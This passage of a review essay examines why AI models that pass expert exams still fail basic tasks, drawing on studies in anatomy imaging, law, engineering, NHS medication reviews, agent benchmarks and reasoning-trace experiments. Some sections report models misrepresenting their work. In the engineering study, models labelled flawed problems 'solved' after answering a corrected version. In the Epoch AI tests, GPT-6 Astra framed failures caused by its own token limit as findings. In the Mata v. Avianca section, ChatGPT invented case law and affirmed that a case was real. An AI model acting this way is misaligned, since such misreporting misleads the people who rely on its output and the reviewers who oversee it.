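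The researchers then marked the two organs with letters, so that a question might read "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" GPT-4o improved only to about 60%. When they kept the same images and markers but removed the organs' names and asked only whether A was below B, it scored over 85%. GPT-4o could compare the positions, but the names seem to have led it to answer from its knowledge of normal anatomy instead. Its left-or-right answers matched normal anatomy 76% of the time and the image only 51%.

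Doctors use left and right from the patient's point of view, which may explain some of those answers but can't explain the whole result. The prompt told the models to go by the image, and they must also have been close to chance on "above" and "below", which don't have this ambiguity.

Newer models also rely too much on what bodies usually look like. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of normal anatomy. They asked simple questions, such as how many fingers a hand has or on which side the heart points. Three medical students with little radiology experience also answered them. Three of the models had also taken the Japanese exam, so their scores on the two tests can be compared directly.

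| | Japanese exam, questions with images | Normal anatomy | Unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.6% | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | 91.1% | 71.8% | 38.9% |
| Medical students | not reported | 91.2% | 83.0% |

A program that ignored the images and always gave the textbook answer would score nearly 100% on normal anatomy and 0% on unusual anatomy, for an average of about 50%. GPT-5 averaged 62% and the students 87%. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the 25 models answered "two" in 96% of cases. They counted five fingers on 74% of the hands that had more.

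How can a model that miscounts kidneys answer 94% of a medical exam's image questions correctly? One reason is that many of these questions don't require the image. *JMed48k* (2026) compares answers to Japanese licensing questions with and without their pictures. Across 20 models, 58.2% of the answers to the questions for physicians were right both ways, and another 10.7% were right only with the picture. So about 84% of the correct answers would have been correct without it. The written description of the patient often provides a shortcut, at least if the exam is supposed to test reading scans. (Pictures mattered much more in the exams for some other professions.)

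The usual ways of improving scores didn't help much with unusual anatomy. In one family of models, the smallest scored 25.0% and the largest, with over a hundred times as many parameters, scored 25.9%. Telling models that the image might show something rare raised the scores of seven models by 4 to 14 points and lowered the score of an eighth. Changing how long GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason changed their scores by at most 4 points.

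Mayer and colleagues also tried a small set of treatment questions whose answers depended on the anatomy. This time, three models did better on the unusual images. Their reasoning suggests that they chose the most cautious option without recognising the anatomy. That option was right for unusual patients and wrong for normal ones. Overall, the models did about as well as a rule that ignores the image.

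Repeating a question doesn't necessarily catch errors of this kind. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models on eye charts made up of the letter E turned in different directions. The models' repeated answers matched 96% to 100% of the time, but their accuracy varied widely. One model scored 25 to 27 points lower in its consumer chat app than through its programming interface, almost entirely because of one orientation. A hospital that tested the model through one and used it through the other would misjudge its accuracy.

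### Chemistry and law

ChemBench, presented by Mirza, Alampara and colleagues in Nature Chemistry in 2025, is a similar comparison in chemistry with more than 2,700 questions. The best models beat the best chemists in the study on average, but they struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident. They were weak at predicting how many signals a molecule produces in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which depends on the molecule's symmetry. The chemists had a drawing of the molecule, while the models had only a line of text encoding its structure. The models may therefore have understood symmetry but failed to reconstruct the molecule's shape.

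*BLT* (2023) tests models on basic legal tasks that lawyers and their assistants do every day, such as finding a cited passage. In one task, the model gets a page from a transcript of witness testimony, with numbered lines, and has to return the text of a given line. GPT-4o, which the researchers added after its release in 2024, was wrong on 13% of these prompts even when the page had only 15 lines.

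At that rate, a model checking 20 lines of testimony cited in a brief would probably get at least one wrong, though a very simple program could check them all correctly.

The researchers then trained a model on tasks of this kind, and it improved both on them and on a more complex legal task. This suggests that the complex task draws on the same basic skills, although practice with any legal text might also have helped. The 13% is best read as a figure from 2024, because GPT-4o is more than two years old and current models do much better at text procedures such as copying out a numbered line when they reason first.

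### Impossible engineering problems

An engineer given a problem with contradictory data should say so before calculating anything. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid version and one made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Two independent methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million.

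In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 millimetres. In the flawed version, a gauge shows that end 2.84 millimetres lower than before, which can't be true. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and marked the problem "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then calculated an answer without the gauge reading and marked the problem "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the false reading.

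The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject 12 out of a combined 90. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved".

These models clearly had the knowledge needed to reject the problem. An engineer who read the whole reply would find the warning and might welcome the corrected calculation, but an automated system that read only the status would pass the answer on. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured part that software would normally read. Eight of the 12 misses involved the same kind of beam problem, where ignoring a suspicious gauge is natural, so the result may not generalise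 to other flaws.

Older models had different weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5 made a relevant check but drew the wrong conclusion on 14 of the 30 flawed problems. Skill at solving valid problems didn't guarantee rejecting flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. Yang and Wang used AI raters, without human checks, to judge whether a reply mentioned the flaw, but the counts of "solved" and "cannot solve" don't depend on those ratings.

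About a day later, the researchers retested four models with the original prompt and with a new one. The new prompt offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows the results with the original prompt, then with the new one.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
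| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

(A usage limit cut short the tests of Claude Sonnet 5.)

The new answer format nearly eliminated the failure, without any instruction to check the problem first. Part of the original failure may therefore have been in reporting the flaw, since "Cannot solve" is an awkward answer for a model that has just solved a corrected version. But Claude Opus 4.8 had mentioned the flaw in only 8 of its 23 original misses, so the new format probably also led that model to check more. The new format also caused three of the four models to solve fewer valid problems.

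Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest with the same prompt. The model behind the service may have changed, or its behaviour may vary more than three runs can show. Either way, a company that relied on the first three runs would have greatly overestimated how many flawed problems the model would reject in the fourth.

### Missing skills and unused ones

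The changes that reduce errors in each field suggest what causes them. Access to the database greatly improved answers about single medical facts, as expected if the models lacked those facts or were unsure of them. The engineering models needed only a better way to report what they had found. GPT-4o's trouble with the position of organs was also a failure to use a skill it had, since removing a few words from the question restored most of its accuracy.

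Simple anatomy looks more like a real weakness. Most of the errors remained despite hints, longer reasoning and larger models, although Mayer and colleagues couldn't determine whether the models failed to extract the details from the image or extracted them and then gave answers that contradicted them. Legal lookup was weak in 2024 but improved with practice. In chemistry, no one can say which kind of failure it was until a fair test gives models and chemists the molecule in the same form.

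The engineering evidence is also more recent. That study includes some of the strongest models of autumn 2026, whereas the anatomy scores come from models of 2025 and earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 improved greatly on the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam*, which suggests that newer models may also be better at counting kidneys, but that exam contains no medical scans that could confirm this.

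## Records of models doing real professional work

Exam questions usually contain all the facts a candidate needs, but a real patient's record may not explain why a doctor prescribed a drug, and it doesn't come with a list of possible answers. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested a model on such records and described its mistakes in enough detail for readers to see which ones involved basic knowledge.

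### Reviewing patients' medicines

A medication review checks all of a patient's medicines for dangerous combinations, wrong doses and missing treatments. Normand and colleagues drew on the records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, one patient's record at a time and asked it to list any safety problems and propose a specific action. The records contained coded entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, but no doctors' notes, and the model had no drug reference to consult.

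The researchers chose many difficult cases. Of the 300 patients, 100 met at least one of ten warning signs for unsafe prescribing. Another 100 had no warning signs but were similar to the first group in age, sex, prescriptions and recent contact with their doctors. The last 100 also had no warning signs, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers then removed 23 patients, mostly because of poor data, leaving 277.

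One experienced clinician, who had not helped develop the system, read each record alongside the model's answer. The clinician judged whether the patient had a problem that needed action, whether the model had found the right problems, and whether its proposed action was appropriate.

The clinician found problems in 206 patients, and the model flagged every one of them. But it got the full list of problems right for only 121, and proposed the right action for 71 of those. It correctly left alone 59 of the other 71 patients, who had no problem. Overall, its output was completely correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

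Even the perfect detection score is probably too high, because the clinician could see the model's answers. When the researchers ran the model again, it flagged more than a third of the patients it had originally left unflagged. They estimate that a typical new run would agree with the clinician about 88% of the time on whether a patient had a problem, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw. This gap suggests that the clinician's verdicts were biased towards the answers they saw.

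### What caused the 178 failures?

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without asking a specialist |
| Applying guidelines without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart medicine in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding how British healthcare works | 30 | Mistaking two tablets that make up one dose for a duplicate |
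| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Describing a heart drug as an opioid |
| Taking steps in an unsafe order | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before discussing an alternative |

They count only the 25 wrong facts as factual errors and the other 153 as failures of contextual reasoning. They conclude that the main obstacle is applying medical knowledge rather than having it, so learning more facts would not fix most of the failures.

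The ratio depends heavily on which failures count as missing knowledge. The paper attributes the 30 failures about British healthcare to "a gap in base knowledge". Counting them that way leaves 123 failures to apply knowledge and 55 from missing knowledge, or just over two to one. In nine of the failures in the first group, the model overlooked safety problems, including patients on methotrexate who weren't getting folic acid, which doctors routinely prescribe with it. In four of the failures in the last group, the model advised stopping a drug immediately when the dose should be reduced gradually. If the model didn't know these facts either, failures to apply knowledge would still be the majority, but only by 110 to 68.

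The prompt may also have inflated the largest group of failures, the 42 of 51 in which the model acted before gathering enough information. It asked for actions that directly resolve the problem and ruled out "Refer to specialist" unless the answer also stated what needed to happen. In the methotrexate case, the model noticed a dangerous interaction with a painkiller and recommended withholding methotrexate. The clinician would have asked a specialist first, because stopping the drug could bring back a serious illness, but a model that recommended only asking a specialist would have broken the prompt's rules. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have contributed to these failures.

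### Why two ramipril tablets?

A 56-year-old woman with several illnesses had two prescriptions for ramipril, a blood pressure drug, one for 2.5-milligram tablets and one for 1.25-milligram tablets. The model mistook the second prescription for an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping it. Her intended dose was 3.75 milligrams, which no single tablet provides, so she needed both tablets. Following the model's advice would have cut her dose by a third.

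To review this correctly, the model had to add the two doses and account for the facts that ramipril doesn't come in 3.75-milligram tablets and that doctors sometimes combine tablets for this reason.

Normand and colleagues suggest that models lack this kind of knowledge because few written sources explain British prescribing habits. That doesn't fully explain this case, since the prompt described duplicate prescriptions as "a common best practice" for reaching a dose that one prescription can't supply. The model may not have known which tablets exist, or it may have had the facts it needed but failed to connect them. Asking it separately about tablet strengths would help show which happened.

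Repeating the full case would also help, because the model's answers varied a lot between runs. When another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1, the best and worst of ten runs for the same patient differed by 0.55 on average. In a new run, some of the 178 failures would probably disappear and different ones would appear.

The model's errors about Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, look more like missing knowledge. The model implied in one case that it contained clopidogrel (which prevents blood clots), in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in a third that it was an opioid. Checking a patient's medicines for dangerous combinations requires knowing what they contain. The three different answers suggest that the model was guessing each time, which an automatic lookup in a drug database could prevent.

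The model's mistake with the frail 80-year-old was different because it was one of judgement, which a quiz on drug facts would not have predicted. She had heart failure and kidney disease, and nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other kinds of heart medicine. The model recommended restarting all of them. This might have been reasonable for a younger patient, but people near the end of life often care more about comfort than about preventing future illness. The doctors' notes that might have explained her treatment weren't in the data.

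A clinician also estimated how much harm each failure would do if someone followed the advice without checking it. About 48% would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm because it recommended immediately stopping verapamil, which the patient needed to control their heart rate. Normand and colleagues warn against being too reassured by these estimates, because adjusting long-term medicines offers fewer opportunities for serious harm than emergency care does.

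Longer reasoning didn't improve the results. With the automatic scoring, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.459 at medium reasoning effort and 0.435 at high effort, a difference that could be due to chance. MedGemma, a smaller model with medical training, scored 0.239. The secure system that held the records couldn't run the largest models, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

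### Research work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested much stronger models on its own work. The test had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research on data centres and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for employees' work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

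While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the limit affected easy and hard questions equally, a model that was right in 90% of the runs it finished would have appeared to be right only about 70% of the time.

This is close to a basic-knowledge failure, because a test can't show what a model can do unless the model has enough tokens to answer. GPT-6 Astra could almost certainly explain what a token limit does, so it probably had the knowledge but didn't use it when interpreting its own results. Claude Sonnet 5 made a similar mistake in the engineering test when it treated a faulty gauge reading as confirmation of its answer.

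Most of the other failures at Epoch don't involve prerequisites. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into practical experiments. A researcher could know all the basics and still have both faults. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a November round with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees, even though Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

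GPT-6 Astra attempted each task only once, so it is hard to know whether it often misreads its own experiments or did so once. The scores also leave out some of what models can do. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

### Do agents lack specialist knowledge?

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, based on projects that took professionals days or weeks. The tasks are for agents, meaning a model plus a "harness", the software that lets it run programs and operate a computer. In one example of the kind of task they wanted, an agent has to move a running cheetah into a video of a different race. Most grading uses fixed checks against an expert's version. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0%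 of the public tasks, but none of the 38 in the hardest group.

Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of a weaker agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach in about three quarters of the failures. They conclude that the main problem is a lack of specialist knowledge, which leads agents to write improvised scripts instead of using the software a professional would choose.

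Normand and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about medicine. In both studies, it can be hard to tell from the finished work whether an agent chose a bad approach because it didn't know a better one or because it knew one but didn't think of it.

Some evidence in *Agents' Last Exam* suggests that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2% of the tasks with the Claude Code harness and 20.4% with another harness, Cursor. That is about 20 tasks compared with 31, so chance may account for part of the difference. But the model had the same knowledge in both cases, so at least some of its failures with Claude Code probably had another cause. Agents may also avoid professional software because they are bad at using it. About a third of the public tasks are meant mainly for programs with a graphical interface, but most agents rarely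 used one.

Even where knowledge was missing, it may not have been basic. A trainee architect learns early which program architects use, but may need years of practice to learn how to simplify a complicated design. Sun and colleagues group both kinds of knowledge together. An agent that fails the whole project also hasn't shown a basic-knowledge failure, which is defined by elementary error alongside expert success. To find such failures, researchers would have to look for elementary mistakes in projects that agents otherwise did well.

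### Court filings that cite invented cases

Court records show what can happen when people rely on a model's work without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury on a flight, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyers responded with a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty.

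An argument from precedent works only if the precedent exists, and this answer depends on an invented one. A lawyer could search a legal database and find that the case is missing, even without understanding the argument.

ChatGPT's legal writing in early 2023 was not expert-level, though. Castel called the legal analysis in one of the invented decisions "gibberish", so a careful reader might have become suspicious without looking anything up. A stronger model could write a much more convincing argument based on a case that doesn't exist, and readers would have less reason to check.

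Cases like this prove that a failure happens in real use and show its possible consequences, but the number of cases doesn't measure how often models invent citations. A case becomes public only if a judge or an opposing lawyer notices the error, and nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and filed accurate citations. A rise in cases could mean that models are making more mistakes, more lawyers are using them, or judges are checking more carefully. A court may also learn that a lawyer used ChatGPT but not which version, so a recent case could involve an old or free model.

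The NHS study avoids some of these problems because the researchers named the model, chose the patients and looked for mistakes in every answer. Its 46.9% isn't a success rate for ordinary patients, because so many of the patients studied were difficult cases. To measure error rates in everyday use, a hospital or law firm would have to record the model's version and settings, then have experts check a random sample of its work, including answers nobody complained about.

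## Experiments on how a right answer arises without the basic knowledge

Records of real work can show that a model made a basic mistake, but they rarely show how it got the harder parts right. To find out, researchers have to change the question, the training data or the model's written reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct pump rate of 15 millilitres an hour but answers incorrectly when asked how many micrograms are in a milligram. It may have seen this exact problem in training and remembered the answer. It may have taken a shortcut, such as picking the only option that looks plausible for a pump. It may have used a sound method that skips the conversion. If the bag contains 1.6 milligrams per millilitre, multiplying the dose by the patient's weight and then by 0.0375 always gives the right rate, here 5 × 80 × 0.0375 = 15. Or it may know the conversion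 and have used it in the calculation, but failed to recall it because of how the direct question was worded.

These explanations predict different results when a tester asks more questions.

| Explanation | The same problem with new numbers | The prerequisite, asked in several ways |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the whole answer | Wrong | May be wrong every time |
| Shortcut | Right only while the shortcut still points to the answer | May be wrong every time |
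| Sound but unusual route | Right | May be wrong every time |
| Knowledge present but not triggered | Right | Wrong in some forms, right in others |

Multiplying by 0.0375 is a sound route, but it gives the right answer for every patient only while the hospital uses the same kind of bag. A random slip on the direct question can also look like any of the four unless the tester repeats the question.

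### Asking for the facts one at a time

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with answers reached through intermediate facts. The researchers used 1,433 questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Each question had a fixed plan; for this one, it was to list the founding members, name their capitals and pick the northernmost. The researchers checked every plan by hand, so a wrong result should mean the model got a fact or a step wrong. In one version, the model saw the whole plan and filled in all the answers at once. In another, it got each sub-question separately, without seeing the original question.

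Sometimes a model's direct answer was right, but following the steps led it to a different one. Going by the paper's figures, this happened for about 8% of GPT-5.1's correct direct answers and 7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's when the models saw the whole plan. For example, when asked directly for the birth date of the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier*, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 5 August 1948. But when it followed the plan, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and gave his birth date instead.

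Madhwal and colleagues suggest that such direct answers come from shortcuts. But a cue in the question could hardly have revealed an exact date here. More likely, the model had memorized the answer to this public test question, or had learned who the right artist was but didn't produce the name when asked for it separately. Both models can also reason before replying, so even a "direct" answer may have gone through the same steps.

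Another case is a mistake only if a building's height includes its spire. Asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park, the model correctly named the Wilshire Grand Center when it answered directly, but named Salesforce Tower when it followed the plan. Salesforce Tower has the higher roof, and the Wilshire Grand is taller only because of its spire.

Some of the disagreements are probably ordinary variation between attempts. On three of the six datasets, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the direct question seven times and treated anything less than near-unanimous agreement as a sign of a possible error. This flagged 68% of its errors, while comparing the direct answer with the planned one flagged 55%.

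With the plan, about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For example, GPT-5.1 first said that work on the world's second-longest road tunnel began in 2002. With the plan, it identified the tunnel as the Yamate Tunnel in Tokyo and gave the correct year, 1992. It evidently had both facts but hadn't combined them in its first answer.

Smaller models gained much more from the plans. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 31.7% to 58.5%, while the strongest models' overall accuracy barely changed. (The scaffolding gain that Cui and colleagues measured with worked examples of prerequisites was small too.)

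In about two thirds of the cases that the researchers classified for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answers were wrong, which they attribute to missing knowledge. At least one of their examples is doubtful. Asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, GPT-5.1 followed the plan, identified the city as Lahore and gave 1,772 square kilometres. The answer key has 310, apparently for Ludhiana in the Indian state of Punjab. The model may have taken the question to be about the Pakistani province of the same name, where Lahore is.

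### Does memorising a question help?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, found that three small open models did worse on test questions they had memorised than on others, the opposite of what we would expect if models passed tests by recall. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and counted as memorised if the model could recite the answer options word for word. Each model had memorised about 7% of the 14,006 questions, and its accuracy on those was 47% lower, on average, than on the rest.

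The result shows that reciting a question and its options doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the options don't reveal which one is correct. A student can likewise memorize an exam paper without having seen the answer key. But the result provides little evidence about where the models' right answers came from.

The researchers then tried to separate rote memory from real learning. They had a stronger model reduce each question to a subject, a property and any necessary background. "How many micrograms are in a milligram?" would become something like "milligram; number of micrograms". This removes the familiar wording while keeping the knowledge. They gave each question a capability score, based on the probability the tested model gave the right option in the new format, and a memorisation score, based on how predictable the text was to that model.

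Xu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned 19.6% of the material by rote and mastered 19.0%, but these figures depend on an arbitrary division. The researchers split each score into five equal bands, making a grid of 25 squares, and counted the four squares in one corner as rote learning and the four in the opposite corner as mastery. If the questions were spread evenly over the grid, each of these corners would contain 16% of them.

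They also report a strong negative correlation between memorisation and capability, but they calculated it from questions in the two opposite corners, which almost guarantees one. The recitation test is therefore better evidence than the "fifth learned by rote". Its result also agrees with the altered medical exams, where models often lost marks when "None of the other answers" replaced a familiar option.

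### Textbooks or patients?

Another approach is to control what a model learns and see which abilities result. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two small models on equal amounts of medical text. Some copies got textbook material that described no patients, some got clinical cases, and others got mixtures of the two. The cases came partly from exam questions and partly from hospital records that showed only what doctors knew at each stage of the patient's stay.

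The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Scores are percentages, except for discharge medicines, which use F1. An F1 score is higher when the model lists more of the right drugs and fewer wrong ones.

| Task | Before training | Textbook material | Clinical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions from MMLU | 71.0 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| Naming a disease's symptoms | 53.2 | 64.7 | 57.7 |
| Diagnosing from typical symptoms | 26.8 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
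| Diagnosing from a hospital record | 72 | 76 | 83 |
| Choosing discharge medicines | 19.4 | 16.2 | 30.2 |

Training on cases carried over to general medical questions, but training on textbooks carried over poorly to patients' records and made the choice of medicines worse. The model trained on cases was better at diagnosing a disease from its symptoms but worse at listing the symptoms of a given disease. This combination would be unusual in a medical student. The difference came from the choice of training text alone.

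However, the case-trained model's knowledge of symptoms also improved during training, and its diagnoses were far from expert level, so this result doesn't show expertise without basic knowledge.

Fan and colleagues call the textbook model's weakness a "knowing-doing gap". Part of the gap may arise because the case-trained model was trained on tasks very similar to the test, while the textbook model was not. The hospital records used for training came from the same database as those in the test and had the same staged format. Records from a different hospital would make a fairer comparison. Missing knowledge also remained the main problem for every version of the model, accounting for about 70% of the errors the researchers classified.

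### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

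They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It saw only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and it learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). The researchers then gave it some extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows Newton's law:

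F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The model's predictions were poor. When the researchers used software to search for a formula that matched the predictions, they got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law under the same conditions.

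In this simulation, a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the force on it can't be calculated from positions alone. The researchers therefore included two known forces from each test system in the extra training. With those forces known, only the distance varies, but the model still failed.

The model could therefore predict orbits without Newton's law, or at least without a form of it that helped with a new task. Kepler's method also predicts orbits well without using forces, so the model was not necessarily using a bad shortcut.

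A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), found that a model can learn either method, depending on its design. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for nearby places. It never learned an accurate map of space, which it would need to measure distances. The new models received ordinary numbers instead, with noise added during training to keep small errors from building up.

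When a new model could see 100 earlier positions, the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from the model's internal values almost exactly, but the force only roughly. When it could see just two, the reverse was true. The first model, called "Keplerian", also made better long-range predictions. Its method was sound but bypassed what a physicist would consider the basic knowledge.

The force was easier to learn in the follow-up because every simulated sun had the same mass. Finding a quantity in a model's internal values also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Still, the original failure evidently had a lot to do with how the researchers fed in the data, so it doesn't show a general limit on transformers.

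Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on records of games almost always chose legal moves. When the models then had to reconstruct the board, they often put pieces in the wrong places. But the wrong board often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one, so the models had learned enough about the position to do the task they were trained for.

The researchers also tested three commercial reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can surely recite Newton's law, so it seems the prompt didn't trigger knowledge they had. The inverse-square pattern could be found in the data. In the example prompt, multiplying either of the first two known outcomes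 by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives about 0.0212. But the models also had to write out 450 numbers in one reply, which may have caused some of the errors.

### Do the written steps matter?

A chain of thought appears to list the basic steps behind an answer, but if the model didn't use those steps, reading them won't show whether it had the knowledge it needed.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, stopped the chain there and made the model answer at once. They compared this with the same chain with the step left intact:

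effect = P(original answer, step intact) − P(original answer, step changed)

They measured the effect once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, which means it changes the probability of the answer by no more than half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations.

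Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so some of the written reasoning matters. The researchers also trained a smaller model on shortened chains of reasoning. It kept its accuracy of 88% on MATH while using 488 tokens per problem instead of 732. This is a reduction of one third, although the researchers describe it as 66%.

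The model may still use a step that gets a low score. If a nurse writes down the same conversion twice, changing one copy may make no difference because the other is still there. Changing the earlier steps as well helps to address this. It also exposed a more worrying case, in which the chain contained a correct check of the result, but the model ignored it, used the altered numbers and gave a wrong answer.

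The problems may also have been too easy to require much writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that steps should matter less on easier questions, because the model can often answer them without those steps. It also reports that only 12.4% of wrong responses from a model that reasons at length, and 1% to 3% of those from other models, began with the model committed to a wrong answer. In most cases, the model could still have reached the right answer when it began to write.

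In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search algorithm called A* took to solve it, and the resulting path. For some of the models, the researchers swapped the steps between mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the maze in the example. These models did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Even the models trained on correct steps often wrote invalid steps and then a correct path.

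Written steps can therefore improve answers without being true, but a wrong step may still harm some models' answers. The maze models saw only irrelevant steps during training, so they couldn't learn to rely on them. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested had learned from ordinary reasoning, and they did much worse without their most important steps.

It is less clear why irrelevant working helps. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against calling these texts "thinking", suggests that a model may just need a consistent pattern to imitate. Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the maze experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the working is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

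### Answering after a row of dots

The extra text might also help simply because it lets the model do more computation before it answers. To test this, researchers replace the reasoning with "filler tokens", such as a row of dots.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of this test, in which dots didn't help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small models could learn to benefit from the dots, but only with specially designed training. Newer models benefit from filler without that training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of a set of maths problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when filler such as "1 2 3" came before the answer.

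*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside a model while it processes the dots. One task was to add two factual values, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task only from 21% to 24%, but it raised Kimi K2's from 27% to 35%. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% with filler.

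The researchers translated the models' internal values at each dot into the numbers they most resembled. In the addition task, the first fact appeared near the beginning of the dots, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can have basic knowledge without using it properly, because it doesn't depend on the wording of a second question.

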